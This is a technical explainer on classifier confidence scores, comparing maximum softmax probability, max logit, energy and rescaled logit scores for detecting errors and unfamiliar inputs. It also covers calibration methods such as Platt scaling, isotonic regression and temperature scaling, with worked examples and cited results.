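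Naive Bayes classifiers have the same problem with related features. Elkan notes that they still tend to rank cases correctly, and recommends finding a threshold by experiment instead of using the one from the cost formula. A bank with dependent detectors can do the same with the sum of their LLRs, but the sum is then only a raw score, and the bank has to repeat the search whenever its costs or base rate change. The ranking is also less reliable if some detectors are near-copies, because the sum counts their shared evidence several times and an independent detector's evidence only once.

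## What is lost when logits are squeezed between zero and one

With two classes and a single logit, squeezing loses nothing, because the logit is the log-odds of the probability. With three or more classes, many systems keep only the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is not enough to recover the logits. If a network produces the logits 8, 6 and 6 for one input and 2, 0 and 0 for another, both inputs have an MSP of 0.787, although their max logits are 8 and 2.

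Some researchers have argued that squeezing logits between zero and one discards useful information, because the maximum logit can be better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The softmax first converts the logits to probabilities, and the MSP then keeps only the largest one. The second step loses far more information than the first.

### The two steps

Adding a constant $a$ to every logit doesn't change the softmax outputs, because $e^a$ cancels:

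$$\frac{e^{z_k+a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+a}} = \frac{e^a\,e^{z_k}}{e^a\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

The logits 8, 6 and 6 are the logits 2, 0 and 0 with 6 added to each, so the two inputs have identical softmax outputs. The softmax loses nothing else, as the logarithm of an output shows:

$$\ln p_k = z_k - c, \qquad c = \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The logarithms of the softmax outputs are the original logits, all shifted by the same amount $c$. Anyone with the full list of outputs can therefore recover the difference between any two logits.

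Taking the maximum discards every number in the list except the largest. The table compares inputs A and B with a third input, C, whose second class scores closer to the top class.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 8, 6, 6 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0.63, −2.10 |
| Softmax outputs | 0.787, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.787, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.787, 0.200, 0.013 |
| MSP | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Max logit | 8 | 2 | 2 |
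| Logit margin | 2 | 2 | 1.37 |
| $c$ | 8.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

The full softmax outputs distinguish C from A and B, but the MSP is the same for all three. The max logit doesn't distinguish B from C.

### The energy score

The shift $c$, which the softmax removes, is the log-sum-exp of the logits and is itself a popular score. Liu and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They called $-c$ the energy, after the physical principle that low-energy states are the most probable, so a familiar input should have low energy. Input A has an energy of −8.24, and B and C both have −2.24.

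For the class with the largest logit, the equation for $\ln p_k$ becomes

$$\text{max logit} = c + \ln(\text{MSP}).$$

The max logit therefore combines the energy score with the MSP. When one class dominates, the MSP is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0, so the max logit and $c$ are nearly equal. They differ by at most $\ln K$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes, and this happens when all the logits are equal.

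### Whether the constant means anything

Most classifiers learn by reducing cross-entropy, the logarithmic score of their softmax outputs. This loss depends only on those outputs, so it doesn't change if the network adds the same constant to all of an input's logits.

Suppose two networks have the same softmax outputs for every photo, but one adds 10 to all the logits for each cat photo and the other adds 10 to all the logits for each dog photo. They make the same predictions and have the same training loss, but ranking the photos by max logit gives a different order for each network. (Adding 10 for every photo, as in the first section, would not change the order.) Cross-entropy gives a network no reason to add a smaller constant for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, so only experiments can show whether networks do.

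Training can still determine the constant indirectly. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is $p_k - 1$ for the true class and $p_k$ for every other class, and these add up to zero. The last layer of a typical network has one set of weights per class, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of these sets. Weight decay, which is common and shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, moves that sum towards zero. After long training with weight decay, the average logit is close to zero for every input.

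If the average logit is zero, the softmax loses no information, because subtracting the average of the values $\ln p_k$ from each of them recovers the original logits. Any advantage of the max logit over the MSP in such a network must therefore come from the differences between logits, which survive the softmax but are lost when only the maximum is kept.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the max logit's advantage over the MSP depended heavily on the classifier. With a network that classified the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, the average AUROC for detecting OOD images was 90.22% for the max logit and 90.08% for the MSP. With a network that classified the 365 kinds of scene in Places365, it was 85.8% for the max logit and 76.0% for the MSP.

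Their explanation is that large sets of classes contain many that look alike. A network may recognise a husky as some kind of sled dog but split its probability between husky and malamute, which lowers the MSP even though the photo is familiar. A hypothetical network with 1,000 classes shows the effect.

| Photo | Logits | MSP | Max logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 12 for husky, 11.9 for malamute, 0 for the rest | 0.523 | 12 |
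| Teapot | 9 for teapot, 0 for the rest | 0.890 | 9 |
| Object of an unknown kind | 7 for one class, 0 for the rest | 0.523 | 7 |

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can't separate the husky from the unknown object, because the top class gets about half of the probability in both photos. Most of the other half goes to a single class for the husky, but is spread over 999 classes for the unknown object. The max logit ranks the two familiar photos above the unfamiliar one.

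The same problem is worse when an image can have several correct labels. If a photo shows a person and a dog, and both classes have a logit of 10, neither softmax output can exceed 0.5 because the outputs must sum to one. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a multi-label network on everyday scenes from the MS-COCO dataset. Applying a softmax to its logits to get an MSP reduced AUROC by 19.6%.

For Places365, the average of 85.8% hides large differences between the types of unfamiliar image.

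| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, max logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 96% |
| Pixels at random extremes | 89% | 93% |
| Computer-generated blobs | 72% | 98% |
| Textures | 65% | 79% |
| Photos of 69 other kinds of scene | 61% | 64% |

The blobs alone account for about half of the gap between the averages. On the photos of other scenes, the most realistic of the five tests, the max logit beat the MSP by only three points, and neither score worked well. For the ImageNet network, the max logit did worse than the MSP on images with pixels set to random extremes (79% against 89%).

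The gain ranged from 3 to 26 points across these tests. Similar classes can't fully explain that range, because they lower the MSP of familiar photos and so should hurt the MSP in every test. The gain also depends on the logits of the unfamiliar images. A photo of an unknown kind of scene can look a lot like several known kinds and so have a high max logit too.

### Detecting errors

A score that detects unfamiliar images well may be poor at detecting the classifier's own mistakes. In the invented example, the network can barely tell the husky from a malamute, so its prediction for that photo is close to a coin toss. A system meant to accept correct predictions should therefore rank the teapot first. The MSP does, at 0.890 against 0.523, but the max logit ranks the husky first, at 12 against 9. A high max logit can show that an image strongly resembles something in the training data without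 showing which class it belongs to.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested the same networks on both tasks, using the FD-Shifts benchmark. The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for convolutional networks, then the standard design for images. Lower values are better.

| Training data | Test images | MSP | Max logit |
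|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos (iWildCam) | Familiar | 62.3 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar | 70.2 | 87.6 |
| ImageNet groups (BREEDS) | Familiar | 8.19 | 11.7 |
| Tissue samples (CAMELYON) | Familiar | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers added | 429 | 421 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet added | 321 | 270 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers added | 533 | 544 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 added | 55.1 | 52.2 |

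On the wildlife photos, the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, was 6.2% with the MSP and 9.0% with the max logit. The MSP also did better on most tests with altered images of known classes, such as blurred photos. The max logit tended to do better when the researchers added images from unrelated new classes, though usually by a small margin.

The tie on the tissue samples fits the argument about average logits. CAMELYON has only two classes, tumour and no tumour. If two logits average zero, the larger one is half the gap between them, so it ranks images exactly as the MSP does.

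In the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues count every prediction on a new class as an error and leave out the errors on familiar images. The usual OOD test ignores whether predictions are correct, so it rewards a score for calling an image familiar even when the classifier misclassifies it. Jaeger and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears and is then given an image of a breed of ape that was absent from its training data. The classifier may still correctly call it an ape, in which case a system that rejects the image discards a correct answer.

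Their criticism is fair when the purpose is to catch mistakes, which many OOD papers give as their motivation. But some users need to know that an input is unfamiliar. A biologist sorting wildlife photos may want to see any animal that the classifier has no class for, and familiar animals that it mislabels are then a separate problem.

The Mahalanobis distance, which uses the network's internal features instead of its logits, showed the same split. With a vision transformer trained on house numbers, it beat the MSP when the test included CIFAR-10 images (48.8 against 52.7). It did worse on familiar wildlife photos, where its AURC was more than twice the MSP's (188 against 86.1). This suggests that the difference between the two tasks matters more than whether a score is bounded.

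More recent evidence also favours the MSP for detecting errors. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) took four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to each of four other datasets, leaving the other layers unchanged. The average AUROC for detecting errors was 0.876 for the MSP, 0.804 for the max logit and 0.784 for the energy score.

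The gap between the MSP and the max logit ranged from 0.17 on photos of scenes to less than 0.01 on retinal scans. Kalita and Singh attribute the energy score's weakness to the new last layers, which leave the scale of the logits uncalibrated. The average may therefore overstate the gap for fully trained networks.

### Rounding to exactly one

Computers often calculate the MSP inaccurately, which the comparisons so far have not taken into account. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994. With two classes, the MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17. Inputs with gaps of 18 and 30 therefore get the same MSP, although the second prediction is far more confident.

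Accurate networks often produce gaps this large. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found rounding errors in 82% of cases.

| Arithmetic | Cases with rounding errors | AUROC for errors | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92% | 69.3% | 7.61 |
| 32-bit | 82% | 85.9% | 3.48 |
| 64-bit | 2% | 94.9% | 0.95 |

The network's accuracy was 98.8% throughout. On the same data, rounding did almost no harm to the less accurate convolutional network, whose AUROC was 93.7% in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

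Rounding can reverse a comparison between scores. For the vision transformer on BREEDS, the max logit had an AURC of 3.49, while the MSP had an AURC of 4.56 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.89 in 64-bit. A researcher using the default 32-bit setting would have concluded that the max logit detected errors better. Jaeger and colleagues warn that the problem affects any study that ranks predictions by the MSP of a vision transformer, including work on OOD detection.

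Fixing this takes little extra computation. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers or dividing them by a constant before applying the softmax. Adding up the other softmax outputs and storing that sum instead of the MSP would also help, because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1.

In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) altered a photo of an arctic fox until a network classified it as a radio with a confidence of 1, then kept altering it. The MSP stayed at 1 while the max logit continued to rise. Their measurements also show a drawback of the max logit. Its typical values differ widely between network designs on the same data, and between classes within one network. A max logit of 20 may be ordinary for one network and extreme for another, so users have to set a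 new threshold whenever they replace the network.

### Rescaling the logits

Rounding doesn't explain every case in which the MSP performs poorly. For the EfficientNet-V2-XL network in the previous section, the error rate among accepted predictions never fell below 5% at any MSP threshold, and it eventually started to rise as users accepted fewer predictions.

The score with which Cattelan and Silva repaired it starts from the max logit. They subtract the average logit $\bar{z}$ and divide by a measure of the size of the whole list:

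$$g = \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \bar{z}|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The subtraction removes any constant added to the logits, and the division removes their overall scale, leaving only their relative spacing. A larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest logits, and Cattelan and Silva choose $p$ using labelled images. With $p = 5$, the husky photo in the invented example gets 0.87 because another class also has a high logit, and the teapot gets 1.00. The unknown object also gets 1.00, so in this example the score helps to spot likely errors but not unfamiliar objects.

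To compare networks with different accuracies, Cattelan and Silva rescale the AURC so that a perfect ranking gets 0 and a random one gets 1. The table compares EfficientNet-V2-XL with VGG16, an older and less accurate network.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Max logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Centred and rescaled max logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

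The raw max logit was the worst score for both networks. Across all 84 networks in the study, it never improved on the MSP by more than 0.01. The rescaled version gave considerable gains for 58 of them, and for the other 26 the MSP was already about as good as any alternative. Tuning $p$ required fewer than 500 labelled images, or less than one for every two classes.

The gains also held on images unlike those used for tuning. A ResNet-50 network was 80.8% accurate on ordinary photos and 58.9% accurate on moderately corrupted ones. To reach 80.8% accuracy on the corrupted photos, a system using the MSP could accept 52.3% of its predictions, while one using the rescaled score could accept 58.6%.

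Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that benefited most from the repair were underconfident, while those with very confident MSPs tended to rank their predictions well. Underconfident networks give too much probability to classes that are almost certainly wrong. For the unknown object in the invented example, the 999 other classes get only about 0.05% each, but together they get 48%. The logit margin ignores all of these classes except the runner-up, which would explain why it worked so well on EfficientNet-V2-XL.

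The cause of the underconfidence is still uncertain. Cattelan and Silva suspect training methods that soften the labels, for example by labelling a photo as 90% teapot and spreading the other 10% over the remaining classes.

Both the logit margin and the rescaled max logit depend only on differences between logits. Cattelan and Silva point out that, because their score uses centred logits, it can be calculated from the softmax outputs alone. The softmax therefore kept the information that repaired EfficientNet-V2-XL, and only the step to the MSP discarded it.

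### The size of the logits during training

Scaling the logits changes the softmax output, unlike adding the same constant to each. Doubling the logits 2, 0 and 0 raises the maximum softmax probability (MSP) from 0.787 to 0.965. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that training increases this scale, so a network keeps gaining confidence even after it has learned to classify its training examples. The logits of unfamiliar images grow along with those of familiar ones, until both kinds of image have MSPs close to 1.

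Wei and colleagues prevented this by dividing the logits by their overall size during training, so that the network could reduce the loss only by changing the proportions between them. They used the ordinary MSP to detect unfamiliar images, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. A CIFAR-10 network trained in the usual way wrongly accepted 50.3% of photos of house numbers, and one trained with the divided logits accepted 8.0%. The average rate over six sets of unfamiliar images fell from 49.5% to 15.7%.

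The improvement was smaller for CIFAR-100, where the average fell from 79.8% to 58.5%, and the figure for photos of places barely changed (81.1% to 80.2%). Still, the CIFAR-10 results show that a score between zero and one can detect unfamiliar images well. Much of the MSP's poor record on CIFAR-10 came from the networks' training.

### Recent tests on unfamiliar images

The max logit's advantage at detecting unfamiliar images has not held up well in newer comparisons. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared it with a new score, LogitGap, which is the average gap between the largest logit and the next largest ones:

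$$\text{LogitGap} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)}\right)$$

Here $z_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest logit. One version of the score sets $N$ to a fifth of the number of classes, because the smallest logits are mostly noise.

The two networks tested were very different. One was CLIP, which compares an image with a written description of each class and was given the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The other was a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that the ResNet-50 wrongly accepted when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

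| Score | AUROC, CLIP | AUROC, ResNet-50 | Unfamiliar images accepted, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.2% | 89.8% | 37% |
| Max logit | 77.0% | 89.9% | 48% |
| Energy | 74.8% | 90.0% | 48% |
| LogitGap | 79.2% | 90.6% | 35% |

The MSP and the max logit have nearly the same AUROC on both networks. At the 95% threshold, however, the max logit accepted 11 percentage points more of the unfamiliar images, so a user who chose between them by AUROC alone could easily make the wrong choice.

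LogitGap gains by using the differences between logits that the MSP discards. Liang and colleagues instead attribute its success to the information lost when the softmax removes the absolute size of the logits. That explanation can't be right as it stands, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change LogitGap either. For example, LogitGap is 2 for both input A and input B in the first table of this section. CLIP's logits measure similarity to each description, and nothing ties their average to zero, so the constant could have carried information about how familiar an image is. Yet the energy score, which consists of that constant, did worst on CLIP.

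Liang and colleagues also prove that LogitGap does at least as well as the MSP if the user first divides the logits by more than $2(K-1)$, which is nearly 2,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Dividing by that much would make the softmax outputs almost equal, and nobody uses the MSP that way, so the evidence for preferring LogitGap in practice comes from the experiments.

Kalita and Singh also found almost no difference between the MSP and the energy score on unfamiliar images. With 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were 0.890 for the MSP and 0.889 for the energy score on photos of house numbers, and 0.853 for both on CIFAR-100. This agrees with the 2019 result for CIFAR-10, where the max logit had almost no advantage either. But a ten-class test is weak evidence about networks with hundreds of similar classes, where Hendrycks and colleagues found the large gap. The CLIP test did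 have 1,000 classes, but CLIP learned from captions, so its result may not apply to an ordinary classifier with that many.

Developers who can't tell in advance which score will work best can store all the logits or softmax outputs for each prediction. From the softmax outputs they can later calculate the logit margin, LogitGap and Cattelan and Silva's score, unless rounding has turned the smaller outputs into zeros. If they store only the MSP, they can't calculate any of these.

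## Turning arbitrary scores into probabilities

The clinic in the earlier example sorted its patients into four groups by raw score and counted the sick in each. It could use the resulting shares, from 0.80 down to 0.01, directly in the cost formula. This method requires patients whose diagnosis is already known. Developers who lack such cases often just rescale the scores to lie between zero and one, which does not make them probabilities.

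### Rescaling without outcomes

Min-max scaling sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, and spaces the rest in proportion:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Quantile scaling replaces each score with the share of scores at or below it. The table shows the results of both methods on the fraud scores of five payments, before and after a sixth payment arrives with a score of 90.

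| Raw score | Min-max, five payments | Min-max, six payments | Quantile, five payments | Quantile, six payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 90 | | 1 | | 1 |

The new payment lowers the fifth payment's min-max score from 1 to 0.09, although the fifth payment itself has not changed. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank would have stopped two of the first five payments and would now let all five through. The quantile scores change much less, because the new payment adds only one to the count, however extreme it is.

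If the bank fixes the minimum and maximum in advance from old data, later scores can fall outside them. With limits of 2 and 10, a score of 11 becomes 1.13, which is out of range. Capping it at 1 makes it indistinguishable from a score of 90.

Both methods keep the order of the scores if every case uses the same reference data, so they don't affect sorting. LM-Polygraph, a library of uncertainty scores for language models, includes both. Neither method uses outcomes, so the results can match observed frequencies only by chance. Quantile scores usually can't match them because they average about 0.5 by construction, whereas the average of calibrated confidences must equal the classifier's accuracy. For example, quantile scores are badly miscalibrated for a classifier that is right 95% of the time.

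### Outlier scores

Outlier detectors often have to work without labelled examples, and their scores come on very different scales. The local outlier factor, for instance, compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. It is about 1 for an ordinary point and higher for an outlier, with no upper limit. For some other detectors, a low score marks an outlier.

Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2011), in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores*, proposed a conversion in two steps.

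1. Transform the score so that ordinary points are near 0 and outliers are well above it. For the local outlier factor, this means subtracting 1 and setting negative results to 0. If low scores mark outliers, the user first reverses the scale, for example with a logarithm.
2. Squeeze the result between zero and one. One option uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the scores:

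$$s' = \max\left(0,\ \text{erf}\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right)$$

The error function, erf, gives the share of a normal distribution that lies within a given distance of its mean. A score at or below the mean becomes 0, a score one standard deviation above it becomes 0.68, and a score two standard deviations above it becomes 0.95.

Converting outlier scores to values between 0 and 1, based on how many standard deviations they lie above the mean, makes it easier to compare detectors or average their scores. But a value of 0.95 is not the chance that the point is an outlier. Suppose a bank has a million payments, all legitimate, with normally distributed scores. About 23,000 would score more than two standard deviations above the mean, and each would get a "probability" of fraud above 0.95.

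In 2006, Gao and Tan tried to estimate real probabilities without labels. Their algorithm alternates between guessing the missing labels from the current probabilities and refitting the probabilities to those guesses. The result depends on the shapes it assumes for the score distributions of ordinary points and outliers, and a user without labels can't easily check those assumptions.

### Platt scaling

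The usual calibration methods need a calibration set of labelled cases that the classifier didn't train on. A large network may classify nearly all of its training examples correctly, so its confidence on them shows little about how often it will be right on new ones.

| Method | Assumption | Numbers to fit | Order of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | The log-odds rise in a straight line with the score | 2 | Stays the same |
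| Histogram binning | The chance is the same throughout each bin | One per bin | Ties within bins, and bins can swap places |
| Isotonic regression | The chance never falls as the score rises | Up to one per case | Ties, but no swaps |
| Temperature scaling | All the logits are too large or too small by the same factor | 1 | Can change with three or more classes |

John Platt introduced his method in 1999 for support vector machines, a kind of classifier whose raw score is a signed distance from a boundary between two classes. It puts the score $s$ through a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers:

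$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The user fits $a$ and $b$ by minimising the logarithmic score on the calibration set. This amounts to logistic regression with the raw score as its only feature.

If we give each of the clinic's 1,000 patients the middle score of their group, the raw scores are 2, 6, 10 and 14, and the best fit is $a = 0.486$ and $b = -5.52$. The fitted probabilities are 0.01, 0.07, 0.34 and 0.78, and the observed shares are 0.01, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.80. Each extra point of raw score multiplies the odds of disease by about 1.6. The clinic can also convert a probability threshold back to a raw score. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.048, which corresponds to a raw score of 5.2.

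The straight-line assumption is exactly right if the scores of sick and healthy patients follow two normal distributions with the same spread. If the true curve has another shape, more data won't correct the fit.

With only two numbers to estimate, a few hundred labelled cases can be enough if both classes are well represented. But if the scores separate the two classes perfectly, the best slope is infinite and every probability becomes 0 or 1. Platt avoided this by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme values. With $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative cases, positives are labelled $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$ and negatives $1/(N_- + 2)$.

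### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

The clinic's column of shares is an example of histogram binning. The user divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the observed share of positives in its bin. The method doesn't assume that the probabilities follow a particular curve, but every bin needs enough cases. In the clinic's second group, 30 of 100 patients were sick, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 40% for the true share. In the lowest group, 6 of 600 were sick, and the interval is 0.4% to 2.2%. Narrower bins would show in more detail how the probability changes with the score, but each estimate would be less certain.

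Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data. It starts with one bin per case, in order of score, and merges neighbouring bins whenever the one with the higher scores has the lower share of positives. The ten predictions in the first section show how this works. From the lowest score to the highest, their outcomes are wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right and right. Merging gives these probabilities of being correct:

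| Score A | Outcomes | Isotonic probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | wrong | 0 |
| 0.58 to 0.78 | two right, two wrong | 0.50 |
| 0.85 to 0.92 | two right, one wrong | 0.67 |
| 0.95 and 0.98 | both right | 1 |

On these ten predictions the calibration is perfect. The AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.79 because some pairs that were in the wrong order are now tied, and a tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. Neither result would hold on new data. The method assigns a probability of 1 to any prediction that scores above 0.95, based on only two correct predictions.

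Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on several kinds of classifier. Platt scaling did better with small calibration sets, and isotonic regression did as well or better with more than about 1,000 cases.

### Temperature scaling

For neural networks with many classes, the most popular method divides all the logits by a single number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

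$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence. At $T=2$, the logits 4, 2 and 1 give a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.63 instead of 0.84. If the network's only fault is that all its logits are too large by the same factor, temperature scaling fully corrects its probabilities. The log-odds of the clinic's overconfident score were twice as large as they should have been, so a temperature of 2 would restore the true shares.

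Temperature scaling takes its name from statistical physics, but Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to 1958, when the statistician David Cox used the same parameter to test whether two-class probabilities were too extreme or not extreme enough. They also show that a user who has only the softmax outputs can get the same result by applying the method to their logarithms. This works because the logarithms differ from the original scores only by a constant.

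Users normally choose the temperature that gives the lowest logarithmic score on the calibration set. This search is easy because, as Mattei and Loureiro prove, the score has a single minimum as long as the set contains at least one error. At that minimum, the average score equals the average that would be expected if the rescaled probabilities were correct.

If the calibration set contains no errors, every reduction in temperature improves the score, so the fitted temperature approaches $T=0$ and the confidence of every prediction approaches 1. A good classifier can easily make no errors on a small set. One with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of getting all 100 calibration cases right. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting the temperature fall below 1, so that the method can never increase confidence.

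Matrix scaling, a more flexible alternative to temperature scaling, computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant, so it can change which class the network predicts. With 1,000 classes, it has about a million parameters to fit. Guo and colleagues found that it did worse than temperature scaling, although later versions with safeguards against overfitting have been competitive.

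Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, works well on new data of the same kind. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) measured four networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling reduced their expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 3.5–4.6% to 1.1–1.8%.

### How temperature can change the ranking

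Temperature scaling leaves the ranking of classes within each input unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. But with three or more classes, it can change which of two inputs has the higher maximum softmax probability (MSP). Many papers state that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of predictions unchanged, but this doesn't always hold across inputs.

A network with 11 classes might give input A one logit of 4, one of 0 and nine of −40. It might give input B one logit of 8 and ten of 0.

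| | MSP at $T=1$ | MSP at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Input B | 0.997 | 0.845 |

The reason is visible in the odds against the top class, which add up one term for each of the other classes:

$$\frac{1-\text{MSP}}{\text{MSP}} = \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)/T}$$

Input A has one competing class with a logit 4 below the top, and the classes at −40 contribute almost nothing. Input B has ten competing classes, each 8 below the top. Raising the temperature increases the term for every competing class, but by a larger factor for those further below the top, and input B has ten of these. Input B has the higher top probability until the temperature reaches about 1.74, and input A has the higher one above that.

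With two classes, the sum has only one term, which depends on the logit margin alone, so the temperature can't change the ranking. With more classes, the temperature determines how much the weaker classes influence the ranking. As $T$ approaches zero, the runner-up's term becomes much larger than the others, and the MSP ranks inputs by their logit margin. As $T$ grows very large, every other class counts about equally, and the MSP ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the average logit. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images are ranked in a different order at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3.

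Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, acknowledge that rescaling can swap the order of some inputs but call those affected a "vanishingly small subset". They conclude that a system needs better scores, not just rescaled ones, to improve its ranking. Kalita and Singh repeat the claim that the ranking doesn't change, though in their results the AUROC on one set of photos rises from 0.950 to 0.951.

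Those changes are tiny, but Cattelan and Silva found a network with a large change. The table gives their rescaled AURC for the MSP, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

| Temperature | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Chosen for the logarithmic score | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Chosen for the AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |

The common claim is roughly true for VGG16. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the right temperature removes more than half of the ranking error and makes the MSP rank almost as well as the logit margin (0.194), as the formula suggests for a low temperature. The temperature that gives the best probabilities also clearly differs from the one that gives the best ranking.

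Users who set a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) before temperature scaling should choose a new one afterwards. No formula converts the old threshold into one that accepts the same predictions, because two inputs with the same MSP before scaling can have different MSPs after it.

### Probabilities close to zero and one

Safety decisions often depend on very small probabilities. A hospital might let a classifier clear scans without a doctor only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the cleared scans are wrong. Suppose the hospital checks $n$ cleared scans and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be $0.999^n$, which falls below 5% when $n$ reaches 2,995. The hospital therefore needs about 3,000 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If it finds one error, it needs about 4,700 cases, and with two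 errors about 6,300. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes ten times as many.

All of these cases must come from the range of scores that the claim is about. If only 5% of scans score high enough for the classifier to clear them, the hospital has to collect 60,000 scans to get 3,000 that qualify. The labels must also have a lower error rate than the one claimed for the classifier. If doctors mislabel one scan in 200, even a perfect classifier will appear to have an error rate of about 0.5%.

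Platt and temperature scaling can produce extreme probabilities without such evidence. The clinic's fitted curve gives a patient with a raw score of 30 a 99.99% chance of disease. The closest evidence is the group with scores above 12, in which 20 of 100 patients were healthy. The 99.99% figure comes from extrapolating the straight line. Histogram binning would give the same patient 80%, which may be too low but is the share of patients with the disease that the clinic observed in that group.

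The ECE is not a good check on extreme probabilities. If a system is right 99% of the time when its stated confidence is 99.99%, the gap is less than 0.01 and looks negligible, but errors are 100 times as common as that confidence implies.

Bins can hide larger calibration errors. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.98, and the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.92. Confidence and accuracy both average 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, discuss the stronger result that no method can reliably estimate the true calibration error for every possible classifier and population. However large the sample, the estimate will be far off for some classifier and population, because the error rate could jump up and down between nearly equal scores.

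Their own measure avoids bins. It sorts the predictions by stated probability and, for each one, takes the outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability. It then multiplies each difference by its neighbour and averages the products. If the probabilities are right, positive and negative products cancel out on average. If they are too low or too high over some stretch, neighbouring differences tend to have the same sign, so the average is positive. On average, the measure never overestimates the squared calibration error, and it comes close to that error if the miscalibration changes smoothly with the score, which is a reasonable assumption for most classifiers.

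### When the data change

A calibration set reflects the conditions under which it was collected. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested calibration methods on data that had shifted from the training data, for example through blur or noise. According to the summary in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), calibration after training fell short under shift, while ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, stayed better calibrated.

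Newer networks have the same weakness. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that calibration after training helped current image models considerably on familiar data and mildly corrupted images. The benefit shrank quickly as the corruption got worse, and under severe shifts some calibrated models had a larger calibration error than their uncalibrated versions. More elaborate methods, such as isotonic regression, also lost much of their advantage over temperature scaling.

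Calibration can backfire if a network is underconfident on clean photos. The best temperature for those photos is then below 1, and applying it raises the network's confidence on every photo, including blurred ones that the network often gets wrong.

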